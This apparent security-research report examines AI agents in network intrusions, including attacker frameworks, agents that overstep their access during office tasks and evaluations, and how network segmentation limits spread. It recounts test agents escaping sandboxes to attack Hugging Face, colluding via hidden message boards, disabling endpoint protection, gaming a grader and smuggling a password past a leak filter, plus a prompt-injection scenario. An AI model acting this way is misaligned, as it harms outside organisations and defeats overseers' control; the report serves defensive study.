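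It is unclear how many of these attacks succeeded. CrowdStrike confirmed that the group was active inside nine organisations, and saw attempts to guess or find passwords at 12 or more others. But Trent cites comments to the press that roughly 70% of targets showed confirmed or moderate-confidence evidence of intrusion, which would be at least 140 targets. The figure of nine is safer for judging lateral movement, because an intrusion can end at the first machine. It may still be an undercount if CrowdStrike could see little of some victims' networks.

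Other attackers have used the same framework, ARTEX. CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026), from early October, reports that an unidentified attacker used it to steal data from financial institutions. ARTEX's author withdrew it the next day, but YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026) reports that attackers still use modified copies and a paid edition, and that one copy contained a backdoor into its user's system.

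Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), written with its security company Mandiant, advises organisations on defending against ARTEX and similar frameworks. It treats attacks that use them as a new kind of intrusion, in which attackers automate most of the work. In September, Google had said that the most advanced attackers were only beginning to move from basic prompts to agents.

Attackers don't need a specialised framework to use agents in an intrusion. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes a suspected criminal who broke into an organisation's cloud systems, then built a team of agents from a coding chatbot, a prompt and instructions they had written. The agents compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours and fixed technical problems without an operator.

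Agents also appear to have operated with little supervision in an attack on a Taiwanese government network. Security Arsenal's *China-Linked APT Deploys 8 Autonomous AI Agents Against Taiwan Government Network* (2026) credits the investigation to Dream, an Israeli security company. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* reports that over about four days in July 2026, agents mapped 21 connected government systems, compromised 85 accounts and took more than 2,564 personnel records.

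### What logs show about autonomy

The investigators saw different parts of these intrusions, which limits what each can say about the human role.

| Case | Investigator | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 espionage campaign | Anthropic | The attackers' use of Claude |
| Ten-hour breach | Unit 42 | Signs of AI use in the attack and the attacker's own claims |
| Campaigns that began on web servers | Dekel and Fakterman | Commands and scripts |
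| Cairn campaign | Unit 42 | Logs that Cairn kept |
| ARTEX campaign | CrowdStrike | Agent transcripts from the attackers' server, plus its own monitoring |
| Credential theft from the cloud | Google | A Mandiant investigation |

A model's developer can read the attackers' prompts but may see little of the victim's network. The victim's logs show which accounts and machines the intruder used, but usually not whether the human operator or an agent chose them. The transcripts that CrowdStrike recovered are valuable because they contain both the operator's instructions and the agents' work.

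Commands issued faster than a person could type them may come from an agent or from an ordinary script, which can also run hundreds of commands without a pause. A command that responds sensibly to an unexpected result is better evidence that an agent chose it, especially when the agent has left a note explaining its choice. Even then, a person may have been watching and decided not to interfere.

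It is also easy to underestimate how much the humans did. Cairn's operators sometimes did research before an operation started, and a reader of the operation's log might credit the agent with knowledge that a person had supplied. In another case, Unit 42 recovered files from an attacker who had set up three AI tools, but found no chat logs for one of them, OpenAI's Codex, so investigators can't tell from the remaining files how much Codex did.

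An agent's own log can also be wrong about whether an attack succeeded. Claude told its operators that it had a working credential when it didn't, and another agent could make the same mistake in a log. To confirm an intrusion, investigators need evidence from the victim, such as a new administrator account or a record of the sign-in.

The percentage of actions that agents perform is a poor measure of their autonomy, even when the logs are complete. Trent reports that the ARTEX agents ran more than 1,500 commands an hour, compared with about 40 for a person at a keyboard. If the operator wrote ten instructions in that hour, the agents would have done over 99% of the actions, but the operator might have used those instructions to choose the victim and tell the agents to avoid protected machines. Anthropic's 80–90% is likewise an estimate of how much of the work Claude did, not how many of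 the important decisions it made.

The human baseline also affects the comparison. A person who kept up the 23.9-second gap that Dekel and Fakterman measured would run about 150 commands an hour, nearly four times the figure Trent gives. Breaks may explain part of the difference, since they lower an hourly average but have little effect on a median gap. An agent can look 17 or 37 times as fast as a person, depending on the comparison.

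### Which intrusions become public

Security companies have an interest in making these attacks sound alarming. Unit 42 ends its account of the ten-hour breach by advertising its own AI defence service. CrowdStrike sells the software that the ARTEX operator wanted to avoid, so that detail is good publicity for the company. Anthropic disclosed an embarrassing misuse of its product, but it also used the case to argue that defenders need Claude.

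These interests affect the language and the choice of figures more than they discredit the basic facts. According to CyberScoop, Unit 42 warned that AI had shifted the balance of power from defenders to attackers, but Andy Piazza, its senior director of threat intelligence, told IT Brew that AI attacks were still rare. In an interview that Unit 42 published, he also pointed to a hype cycle driven by demand for stories about AI's impact. He spoke to IT Brew before Unit 42 published its November investigations, so "rare" may be out of date.

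Some evidence comes from outside the security industry. Tenable reports that Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed the July attack, and the FBI has warned that ARTEX remains in use. Several companies have also described similar tools. *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (Zorz, 2026) covers findings from CrowdStrike and Kaspersky, a Russian security company, on attacks that used ARTEX and a similar platform, CyberStrikeAI. These reports make it very unlikely that companies invented agent-run intrusions for marketing, but they don't confirm the details of each case. Bot Mutiny notes that no government or victim had publicly confirmed CrowdStrike's findings on the 200 targets.

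Unreported failures are a more serious problem for anyone estimating how well agents work. An agent that fails to get past a login page leaves little for a security company to investigate. If a person then breaks in by hand, investigators probably won't mention AI in their report.

Unit 42 found one example by luck. According to Breached.company, an attacker's DeepSeek-based agent accidentally published its operator's working files on the internet. The agent had failed in two autonomous attacks, according to Security Affairs' *AI Runs the Hack*. The attacker had meanwhile used manual methods to take data from three organisations and run commands on 11 Marimo notebook servers.

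Published cases can also understate attackers' use of agents. CrowdStrike learned about the ARTEX campaign partly because the attackers left their server exposed. A more careful group might succeed without leaving any sign that it used agents, and its victims would record an ordinary intrusion. EconoTimes reports that JPCERT/CC, Japan's computer emergency response organisation, is tracking 600 to 700 servers in an investigation of suspected AI attack infrastructure. Many may be unrelated to successful intrusions, but they suggest that the published cases are a small part of the activity.

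The public cases are therefore good evidence that agents can carry out real intrusions, but poor evidence of how often they succeed. Even the campaigns with a known list of targets don't give a reliable success rate. The figures are ten of at least 19 organisations in the Cairn campaign and nine of more than 200 in the ARTEX campaign, but the investigators had different evidence and counted different things.

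### How real intrusions differ from tests

In both research and real intrusions, agents explore an unfamiliar network, find credentials, use them on other machines, and try something else when a method fails. Attackers have also adopted solutions that helped research agents. ARTEX's shared record serves much the same purpose as the stores of findings in Incalmo and Cochise, and the agents in the ten-hour breach passed information to one another in structured files.

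The attackers generally relied on weaker models than the best ones in AISI's tests. Cairn used Zhipu's GLM 5.2 in 13 operations and versions of DeepSeek V4 in the other 12. The agents succeeded largely because their victims had made familiar mistakes. In one ARTEX intrusion, the agents used keys the victim had never replaced, which came from a 2022 copy of a mail server. None of these cases shows an agent doing research as difficult as GPT-6.2 Astra's on Zero Energy. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Google found a closer case, in which a framework turned software flaws into working attacks by itself.

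Real attackers also face obstacles that most tests leave out, the first being the model's safeguards. AISI removed these for its tests on Zero Energy, but the spies in 2025 had to deceive Claude and eventually lost their accounts. Safeguards are less of an obstacle for attackers who choose a model with weak ones or run a model privately.

Attackers also have to decide what is worth stealing. In a company with millions of files, an agent may spend hours collecting worthless ones, and its operator needs some way to notice when it has made up a result. A test is simpler because the agent receives one objective and a program can check whether it succeeded. Ordinary business rules can also hinder an agent, as the rule against unapproved changes did in the ten-hour breach. Few practice networks require a colleague to approve a change before it takes effect.

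However, attackers can choose easier targets. An agent in Zero Energy had to take over one particular network, but the ARTEX operator had more than 200 to try and could skip the difficult ones. The agents could also avoid protected machines inside a network. A test that measures success against one well-defended company may therefore underestimate how many companies an attacker could break into in a week.

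Attackers may also use more tokens on a single target than evaluators do. According to Trent, planning alone used about 1.4 billion input tokens in one ARTEX intrusion. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used about a nineteenth as many tokens in total. The ARTEX figure suggests that at least some attackers will keep an agent running well past AISI's token limit on The Last Ones. It doesn't mean the intrusion was 19 times harder, because agents often reread the same records each time they plan.

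## Do agents given ordinary tasks go beyond the access they were meant to have?

In each of those intrusions, a person wanted to break in. Calder Freight also has to think about the agents it installs, which start inside the network with valid credentials and ordinary work to do. An outsider may hijack one of these agents, or the agent may overstep while trying to finish a job. In either case, the damage depends heavily on what the agent can access.

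### How a workplace agent gets its access

The simplest arrangement is delegation, where Dana lets an agent act for her and it can open whatever she can. Its permissions can't exceed hers, but hers are broader than anyone intended because she still has administrator rights on the reporting server. She may have forgotten about those rights, but an agent looking for a missing billing report could well find them, and the server's log would show only her name.

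An agent with its own service account has the same permissions no matter who is asking. If Calder's help-desk agent can reset passwords, anyone who can message it can try to get a password reset, including people who don't have permission to reset passwords themselves.

An agent that works across several applications usually holds a separate token for each. An application can limit its token to certain actions, such as reading email but not sending it. Each limit may be sensible on its own, but the email provider doesn't know what the same agent can read in the ticketing system.

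Suppose Dana's assistant can read her email, the company's shared documents and the IT tickets. She asks it why the Leeds depot's invoices look odd this month. It finds a ticket to close eleven accounts at the depot on the 30th, a shared spreadsheet that matches account names to staff, and an email, copied to the billing team, about the depot's lease ending. The assistant combines these and tells Dana that the depot is about to close and which eleven people will probably lose their jobs. Dana has permission to read all three records, so the assistant has broken no rule. A person could also have worked this out, but only if they had thought to look.

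Now suppose customers can open tickets by writing to Calder's support address, and one of them includes a line telling the assistant to look up the Leeds staff and put the answer in its reply. If the model follows that line, it sends the customer information that outsiders don't have permission to read. This prompt injection works because the same agent can read private records, read text from outsiders and reply to them. If the assistant could read tickets but not answer them, the information about Leeds would reach no one but Dana.

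### Irregular's office experiments

Prompt injection needs an attacker, but in *Emergent Cyber Behavior*, published in March 2026, Irregular tested whether agents would attack a company's systems without one. It built a network for an invented company, MegaCorp, and gave agents three routine jobs: answering questions from an internal wiki, fetching files for a backup server, and turning technical documents into social media posts. The agents' standing instructions didn't mention security or hacking.

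In the wiki test, a user asked who the next chief executive would be and when the current one would leave. Only a restricted report had the answer. One agent searched for it while another supervised, with instructions that included "Do not take no for an answer!" When the searching agent reported that it lacked access, the supervisor kept sending it back with increasingly urgent demands. The searching agent then found a weakness in the wiki, used it to gain an administrator's permissions and gave the user the restricted information.

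Endpoint protection on the backup server blocked the agent's download because the file was malware. The agent was likely to give up at this point, but in one run it found an administrator's password in a file, used it to turn off the protection and completed the download.

In the third test, a user asked for a post containing a password and claimed that management had approved it. The agents refused in most runs. In some of the others, the writing agent persuaded the reviewing agent to go along, and they disguised the password to get it past a filter meant to stop leaks.

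Only the wiki test fits Irregular's description of all three tests as free of adversarial prompting. In the other two, an attacker or a dishonest insider made the request, so they partly test hijacking, even though the agents themselves chose how to get around the defences.

Irregular reports offensive behaviour in "a meaningful fraction of runs" but doesn't give counts or say which model did what. According to the Irish Examiner's *'Exploit every vulnerability'*, the agents used public models from Google, X, OpenAI and Anthropic.

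The instructions probably contributed. Irregular points out that designers often tell agents to be creative or to treat a task as urgent, because this helps them finish more work. But it doesn't report how often the agents attacked without such instructions. That comparison would be easy to run, and companies could learn from it whether rewriting a prompt is enough to prevent attacks, though Irregular thinks it isn't. Irregular also says that MegaCorp followed conventional good practice, including least privilege, but this seems inconsistent with the backup agent being able to read a file containing an administrator's password.

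Irregular cites two cases from outside its experiments. In February 2026, a coding agent trying to stop a web server was asked to authenticate, and instead found another way to get full administrator rights without asking. In the other, a model collected access tokens from its environment, including one it had identified as another user's. The first case rests on a Reddit post, so it is weak evidence by itself. But in both cases, as in the wiki test and the case of the assistant that changed a gym's booking system, the agent met an obstacle during an ordinary task and worked around it.

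### The Hugging Face intrusion

The most extensive public case began with tests at OpenAI. When OpenAI investigated afterwards, it found that one of the first signs came on 8 May 2026, when an agent in training was trying to fill in a spreadsheet. The agent needed files from Google Drive but had no internet access, so it tried to break into a shared software service to get online, and failed. Within days, other agents were using the same service to leave notes for one another, and by 26 May some had reached the internet. An internal team noticed some of this activity around the same time.

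A clearer warning came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool picked up suspicious scanning. Responders traced it to agents taking ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to attack a particular piece of software and retrieve a flag. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue. A week later, the agents' activity knocked out the shared service. OpenAI rebuilt it, blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed the tests on 7 July.

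From 8 July, agents got out of the test environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in that service. On 10 July, one of them found 14 Hugging Face credentials that were already exposed on the internet and shared them with the others. Between 11 and 13 July, agents moved laterally through Hugging Face's network and ran code on 41 of its production servers, although nobody had told them to attack the company. They escalated their privileges to full control of at least one machine and administrator-level access to a connected cluster, collected more credentials, and downloaded four private code repositories and a limited amount of internal data.

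Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous agent system, but the company didn't know which model was behind it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, the same day agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, the agents could read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems. OpenAI connected the two incidents on 20 July and disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

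Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* quoted OpenAI's first explanation, that the models had become "hyperfocused" on obtaining the test's solution. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI on behalf of the evaluation organisation METR. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* reports that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

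Within hours of setting up their main message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read ExploitGym's published paper and concluded that a grader would check whether they had used the intended weakness. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that grader worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this, so the agents could have submitted their flags and passed without attacking anyone.

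The agents' records show that they often recognised they had gone too far, even if the agent "wasn't trying to break things", as Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune (2026). The test's instructions allowed each agent to use only one specified weakness. Agents wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside the task, but carried on. One paused because it had no authority to harm a real company's systems, then resumed when another agent posted "GO", which it treated as permission. Others refused to take part.

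The investigators had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to do much of the reading, and they warn that its summaries may be too charitable to the agents. The details of the agents' motives are therefore less certain than the intrusion itself, which Hugging Face documented from its own logs.

### Other tests that reached real organisations

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems, affecting three organisations. Irregular provided the test environment. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a set-up mistake left a connection open, so Claude mistook real companies for part of the exercise.

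Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. This rate doesn't measure how likely an agent is to overstep when it meets an obstacle, because many of the runs may have given the agent little reason to look beyond the exercise.

The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it was attacking a real company, but never stopped for that reason. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the open internet, then reasoned that it was in a simulation after all. A newer research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't act as its developers intend. The faulty set-up explains why the attacks began, but not why Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that the company was real.

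In the case AISI disclosed in August 2026, it had deliberately given all the agents internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cyber range challenge with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, across nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

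In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. The agent also sent harmful files and messages to people and planted text intended to make other AI systems run malicious code. Another agent left public instructions that later agents found and used. Because some runs influenced others, the rate of nine in 43 is hard to interpret. AISI found no resulting harm.

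### Persistence, safeguards or permissions?

The organisations' explanations differ partly because their tests did.

| Tests | Assigned work | Safeguards | Internet access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular | Office tasks | Those built into public models | Allowed in the wiki test |
| OpenAI (ExploitGym) | Attacks on specified software | Reduced | Supposed to be blocked |
| Anthropic | Attacks on fictional targets | Misuse filters off | Open by mistake |
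| AISI | Attacks on practice networks | Misuse filters off | Open on purpose |

Over-persistence has the best numerical evidence. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that some may have been impossible. These tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that came up on the agents' message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to appear there as one that some model had solved. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to join in.

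Agents can overstep even when the task is possible within the rules. Some of AISI's prompts wrongly led agents to believe that they couldn't succeed within the rules, but agents also overstepped in runs where they had everything they needed.

OpenAI's training may have encouraged this persistence. In one exercise, an agent had to give a post on a practice social media site a particular update time, but the site had no setting for this. The agent gave itself full control of the machine, changed the time and received a reward. OpenAI found that such behaviour became more common during one training run. This episode may be more worrying for a company like Calder than the hacking tests, because the task was so ordinary.

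Little stood in the agents' way because safeguards were missing. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI later found that the tendency to attack systems outside the task can fall more than a hundredfold when a model runs with the software and instructions that customers get. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products behave better than its test models. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic stresses that both its own tests and AISI's deliberately left out cyber safeguards. It also says that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour it found.

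Safeguards that make agents overstep a hundred times less often may still leave a problem at scale. Suppose that agents without safeguards overstep in 1% of the tasks where they get stuck, and agents with safeguards in 0.01%. A company whose agents get stuck 10,000 times a day would still have about one case a day. Safeguards designed to detect hacking may also miss the mildest cases, such as an agent using a password it found in a shared folder to repair a report.

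Jungco's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests* puts more weight on permissions and oversight, and recommends least privilege. This fits Irregular's backup server case and AISI's tests, where agents had access to the whole internet but needed only some tools from it. It explains less of the Hugging Face intrusion, because those agents started with few permissions and gained most of their additional access through software flaws and exposed credentials. Still, OpenAI had connected supposedly isolated agents to the same copy of a software service, which made the message board possible.

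Persistence therefore seems to be the best explanation for why agents looked for another route. How far they got depended more on their permissions and the lack of safeguards.

### From the test to the office

Most of these tests told the agents to attack something, which limits what Calder can learn from them. An agent already attacking a practice server can go too far just by misjudging or ignoring where the exercise ends, whereas Dana's assistant would have to start an attack while sorting invoices. The assistant would also normally have safeguards, a smaller budget and far fewer agents running alongside it than the tens of thousands OpenAI launched at once.

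Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, cautioned after Anthropic's disclosure that reports from two laboratories in nine days didn't establish an industry pattern. AISI's report followed within a week, and Axios notes that Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during testing. The pattern is now clear enough in tests of hacking ability, but the law firm's caution still applies to ordinary work. AISI says it has no clear indication of similar activity outside testing.

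An office could be harder for agents in other ways. Agents there routinely get tasks they can't complete as assigned, because a folder is locked or the only person with access is on holiday. An office agent also has real credentials from the start, so it may not need to hack anything to go beyond its intended access.

The evidence from ordinary tasks is mainly Irregular's wiki test, a few episodes in OpenAI's training and scattered user reports. It shows that agents sometimes treat a refusal of access as a problem to solve, but gives no rate that Calder could apply to its own agents. A more useful study would give agents thousands of ordinary jobs with the usual safeguards on, block some with a permission error, and count how many agents stop and ask.

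The difference between testing and ordinary use also matters to regulators. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI about the Hugging Face intrusion, according to Axios, and the European Commission reportedly plans to investigate both OpenAI and Anthropic. But the EU's AI Act exempts much of the research and testing companies do before putting a model on the market, which could limit what the Commission can do about such incidents.

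## Does dividing a network into segments contain a capable agent?

Calder Freight can't count on an agent to stop when a system refuses its request, whether the agent works for an intruder or for Calder's own billing team. But Calder can limit what the agent can reach from any one machine. Security teams have long used segmentation to limit human intruders in this way. Every form of segmentation leaves some connections open, because Calder's machines have to communicate for the company to operate.

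### What each form blocks

The simplest form of segmentation is a set of zones with firewalls between them. Calder might put its laptops in one zone, its business servers in another and its domain controllers in a third. A firewall checks each attempted connection between zones against a list of permitted connections and blocks any that aren't on it. An intruder on Dana's laptop then can't connect to the payroll database, even with the right password.

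The firewall doesn't block traffic inside a zone, so the intruder can still attack every other laptop. It also has to let laptops contact a domain controller to sign in and let billing staff open the reporting server. If Calder's rule for the reporting server allows only the web page that displays reports, Dana's forgotten administrator rights are hard to use from her laptop. If it allows any traffic from laptops to the server, her original route is still open.

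Micro-segmentation gives each workload (a program or service and the machine that runs it) its own rules. Basta, Ikram and colleagues explain in *Towards a Zero-Trust Micro-segmentation Network Security Strategy* (2021) that this limits an intruder's movement even after they have got past the outer defences. Calder's laptops could refuse connections from one another, and the reporting server could accept them only from the billing team. But Calder would have to work out what every program needs. A rule that is too strict stops somebody's work, which tempts administrators to add exceptions. A central system also has to send the rules to every machine, and an intruder who controls that system can rewrite the rules.

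Administrator tiers and separate forests divide authority rather than network connections. Tiers would have kept Omar's session off the reporting server. If Calder kept payroll in a separate forest, an intruder who took over the office domain would not automatically control payroll. The intruder might still get in through something the two forests share, such as a configuration that lets one accept sign-ins from the other, a person who administers both, or a backup system with powerful access to each.

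Calder can also allow its servers to connect only to a short list of outside addresses. This makes stolen data harder to copy out, and it can cut off a captured machine from an agent that runs on the attacker's own computers, because the machine usually has to connect out to receive instructions. An intruder may still be able to pass information through approved destinations such as cloud storage.

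Some agents may not need an outside connection. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) tested an agent that used a publicly available model and copied itself from machine to machine. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that captured machines with suitable graphics processors could run the model for later copies. The agent might then keep spreading after its creator's server went offline.

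### One server that reaches everything

A small calculation shows how much the remaining connections matter. Suppose Calder has 100 workstations in ten groups of ten, isolated from each other. Each workstation can connect to the other nine in its group and to a shared server that installs software updates on all 100. Assume that an intruder who controls one workstation takes over the other nine in its group, and takes over the server with probability q. If the intruder takes over the server, it also takes over the other 90 workstations.

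The intruder always gains the nine neighbours. With probability q, they also gain the server and 90 more workstations, which is 91 machines. The expected number of further losses is therefore:

9 + 91q

With the network segmented, an intruder who has a one-in-ten chance of taking the server gains about 18 machines on average, and one who has a nine-in-ten chance gains about 91. On an undivided network, the intruder would gain the other 99 workstations whether or not it took the server, so the expected loss would be 99 + q, where q is the probability of taking the server. Segmentation therefore reduces the expected loss by 90(1 − q). The same firewall rules at Calder save an average of 81 machines against the weaker intruder but only 9 against the stronger one.

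The outcomes are also more uneven than the averages suggest. In this example, Calder loses either 9 machines or 100. Against the weaker intruder, it has a 90% chance of losing 9 and a 10% chance of losing 100, which averages to about 18.

The table compares the expected losses for four ways of arranging the same workstations.

| Arrangement | q = 0.1 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undivided network, one server | 99.1 | 99.5 | 99.9 |
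| Ten groups, one shared server | 18.1 | 54.5 | 90.9 |
| Every workstation isolated, one shared server | 10.0 | 50.0 | 90.0 |
| Ten groups, two servers with five groups each | 13.1 | 29.5 | 45.9 |

Isolating every workstation would be a lot of work, and against the strong intruder it saves less than one machine compared with the ten groups. Splitting the server roughly halves the loss, but the two servers have to be properly separate. If one administrator account controls both, that account creates the same weakness as the shared server.

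An agent can raise q by being more skilled or by trying more often. If each attempt on the server has a 10% chance of success, attempts are independent and nobody intervenes, ten attempts raise q to 65% and the expected loss to about 68 machines. The increase is smaller if the agent repeats the same mistake. But an agent that can find unknown weaknesses, as GPT-6.2 Astra did in Zero Energy, may need only one good idea. A company that estimated q from its experience of ordinary criminals could badly underestimate it for such an agent.

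### When two barriers fail together

Calder could protect the shared server with two barriers, such as a firewall rule and a separate administrator sign-in. Suppose each fails 10% of the time. The chance of getting past both is:

chance that the firewall fails × chance that the sign-in fails when the firewall has failed

If the two barriers fail independently, the chance that both fail is 10% × 10%, or 1%. But if the same people run the firewall and the server and use one account for both, an intruder who steals that account gets past both barriers. The sign-in might then fail half the time when the firewall has failed, which would raise the chance to 5%. If it always failed in those cases, the chance would be 10% and the sign-in would add no protection. Expected losses in the ten-group network would be about 10 machines at 1%, 14 at 5% and 18 at 10%.

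Two barriers can fail together because they rely on the same flawed product, the same mistaken map of the network or the same control console. Less obviously, they can also fail together because an attacker is skilled enough to get past both. Suppose nine intruders in ten can't get past either barrier, and the tenth can get past both. Each barrier stops 90% of intruders, and the two together also stop 90%. Calder could have good records showing that each barrier works and still be wrong to multiply the two 10% failure rates and expect only 1% of intruders to get through. If a new model gives many more attackers the skill to get past both barriers, both will become less effective at the same time.

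OpenAI drew a similar lesson from the Hugging Face intrusion. In its technical report, the company recommends several overlapping, independent controls for each security objective. It also recommends extra protection for the systems that run the controls, because agents may attack those systems too.

### Tests with agents

The most useful experiment would be to run the same agent on the same network with and without segmentation, but nobody appears to have published one. This is surprising because researchers would only need to keep the machines, accounts and weaknesses the same, turn the firewall rules on or off, and count how many machines the agent reached.

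*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* comes fairly close to answering this question. In its undefended tests, Claude Opus 4.6 had up to an hour on each of eight MHBench networks and captured 67 of 164 flags. On one network of 30 machines in four subnets (separate sections of a network), Opus captured 20 of 30 flags, so the subnets clearly didn't confine it to its starting point. But the researchers then varied the defenders and not the layout, so the results don't show how far Opus would have got without the subnets.

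Earlier tests suggest that segmentation hinders weaker agents. Incalmo failed completely in the three networks that required a second scan from a captured machine, while Cochise took over all of Game of Active Directory, which has no internal barriers. Segmentation does not necessarily explain the whole difference, because the models, weaknesses and objectives also differed, and a stronger model might have scanned again.

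In the worm experiments, an agent spread through a vulnerable network of 33 machines. Over 15 seven-day runs, it gained administrator access to an average of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* argues that segmentation would still break the worm's routes. It would break any route that the rules block completely, but the worm's spread on this network can't show how many routes would remain if the network were divided.

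The worm's creators also had to contain it. They enforced the isolation in the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machines, where an agent with full control of a virtual machine still couldn't change the isolation. A company can apply the same principle by keeping a firewall's controls off the network it divides.

In the simulated networks studied in *Proving the Utility of Large Language Models in Cybersecurity Simulations* (2026), an attacker that took the firewall rules into account consistently found routes of several hops through the permitted connections. The attackers were short programs written by a language model, and they ran in a fraction of a second without breaking into any real machine. This is weak evidence about intrusions, but it suggests a risk in checking firewall rules one at a time, since rules that are each reasonable can together open a route from a laptop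 to the payroll database.

Most practice networks probably understate the value of segmentation because they contain so many weaknesses. If every server has a flaw, almost any permitted connection lets an agent capture another machine. Mamun and colleagues note that researchers know little about how agents perform where weaknesses are rarer. On a well-maintained network, the few services an agent can reach might all be secure, and segmentation would then protect the weak ones behind them.

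### Evidence from human intruders

The best evidence from working organisations comes from tests by human attackers. CISA (2023), the American government's cybersecurity agency, described an attack by its red team, which attacks organisations with their permission to test their defences. The organisation had divided its network by location and by logical boundaries. The team used deceptive emails to get into workstations at two sites, and later into a third machine. From there it moved to a misconfigured server and took over the domain controller.

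The team then used forged credentials to move between sites. It eventually gained full control of every workstation connected to the server that managed the organisation's devices, and used some of them to approach the sensitive business systems it was looking for. That server played much the same role as the shared server in the 9 + 91q example. The boundaries between sites could not contain an intruder who controlled the systems that every site relied on, though they may have slowed the team down.

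This is good evidence that segmentation can fail in a real organisation against skilled people. But it is a single case with no unsegmented network for comparison, and reports of assessments in which segmentation held are less memorable. An agent might not match a red team's judgement, particularly in deceiving staff. However, the red team's later moves, from a misconfigured server to the domain controller and on to other machines, resemble what agents have done in practice networks.

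Organisations also leave known gaps open. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024) describes another red-team assessment, in which the organisation's leaders had put off dealing with a weakness that their own security team had found, and had misjudged how likely an attacker was to use it and how much harm would follow. A known firewall exception can survive for years in the same way.

*Only 13% of OT Network Segments Are Fully Isolated* (Kovacs, 2026) covers an analysis by the security company Forescout of network segments containing operational technology (OT). Industrial and medical devices often shared a segment with other company equipment. Forescout sells network security products, so it benefits when companies worry about this, and its data may not represent companies in general. But the finding fits CISA's experience that a network can have boundaries on paper and still be well connected.

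Academic models give more favourable results. Basta and colleagues estimated that micro-segmentation reduced a network's exposure and improved its resistance to attack by 60–90%. They calculated this from graphs of connections and attack routes, without testing the network against an attacker, and one of the four authors worked for the security company ditno. They also say that earlier research had almost never assessed the effects of micro-segmentation.

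*Enterprise Cyber Resiliency Against Lateral Movement* (2019) used a graph of users, machines and applications. Without preventive measures, an intruder could compromise more than half of the machines. Segmentation and hardening (closing weaknesses on individual machines) together greatly reduced that share, but the combined result doesn't show how much of the reduction came from segmentation.

Such percentages can mislead because an intruder needs only one route. In the example with 100 workstations, dividing them into ten groups removes 91% of the direct links between workstations. But this reduces expected losses by only 9% against an intruder who takes over the shared server nine times in ten. Calder can use a graph to find its worst connections, but it may still face most of the danger after removing most of its connections.

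### Two boundaries that failed

Both Astra models took over the research forest in Zero Energy, but a mistake in the range's router makes it less clear that separate forests fail to contain the strongest agents. According to Zorz, the mistake let the models make their traffic appear to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected services and domain controllers without first capturing any of the outer machines.

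An agent that can contact the research domain's controllers directly may not need to take over the corporate forest first, so the result doesn't establish that either model can cross from a forest it controls into another. It does show that a forest boundary offers little protection when an agent can reach the services behind it and is skilled enough to break into them. AISI could test the forest boundary itself by correcting the router and rerunning the same models.

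AISI spent five months on the network with specialist help, yet a mistake involving a single router undermined its outer boundary. A company that changes its firewall rules every week should expect similar mistakes. OpenAI warns that gaps can come from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks, and recommends that organisations continually use their own agents to try to break the boundaries they rely on.

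The Hugging Face intrusion involved a connection that OpenAI had allowed on purpose. OpenAI ran its test agents in separate containers and restricted their internet access, but the agents needed software packages, so it let them use an internal package service and gave many of them the same credential for it. The agents could already write to the service with that access, so they didn't need to break in to create their early message board.

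When one agent later tried to reach the internet directly, OpenAI's outbound controls blocked it. The agent then got out through the package service. In terms of the earlier example, the barriers between the groups worked reasonably well, but the shared server was compromised.

After the outage in early July, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new work and restricted the requests agents could make. Within days, agents were passing messages in folder names and had found another unknown flaw. OpenAI eventually removed the service from the research environment. At first it also blocked all outbound connections from agents' workloads, a much stronger form of segmentation than it had started with.

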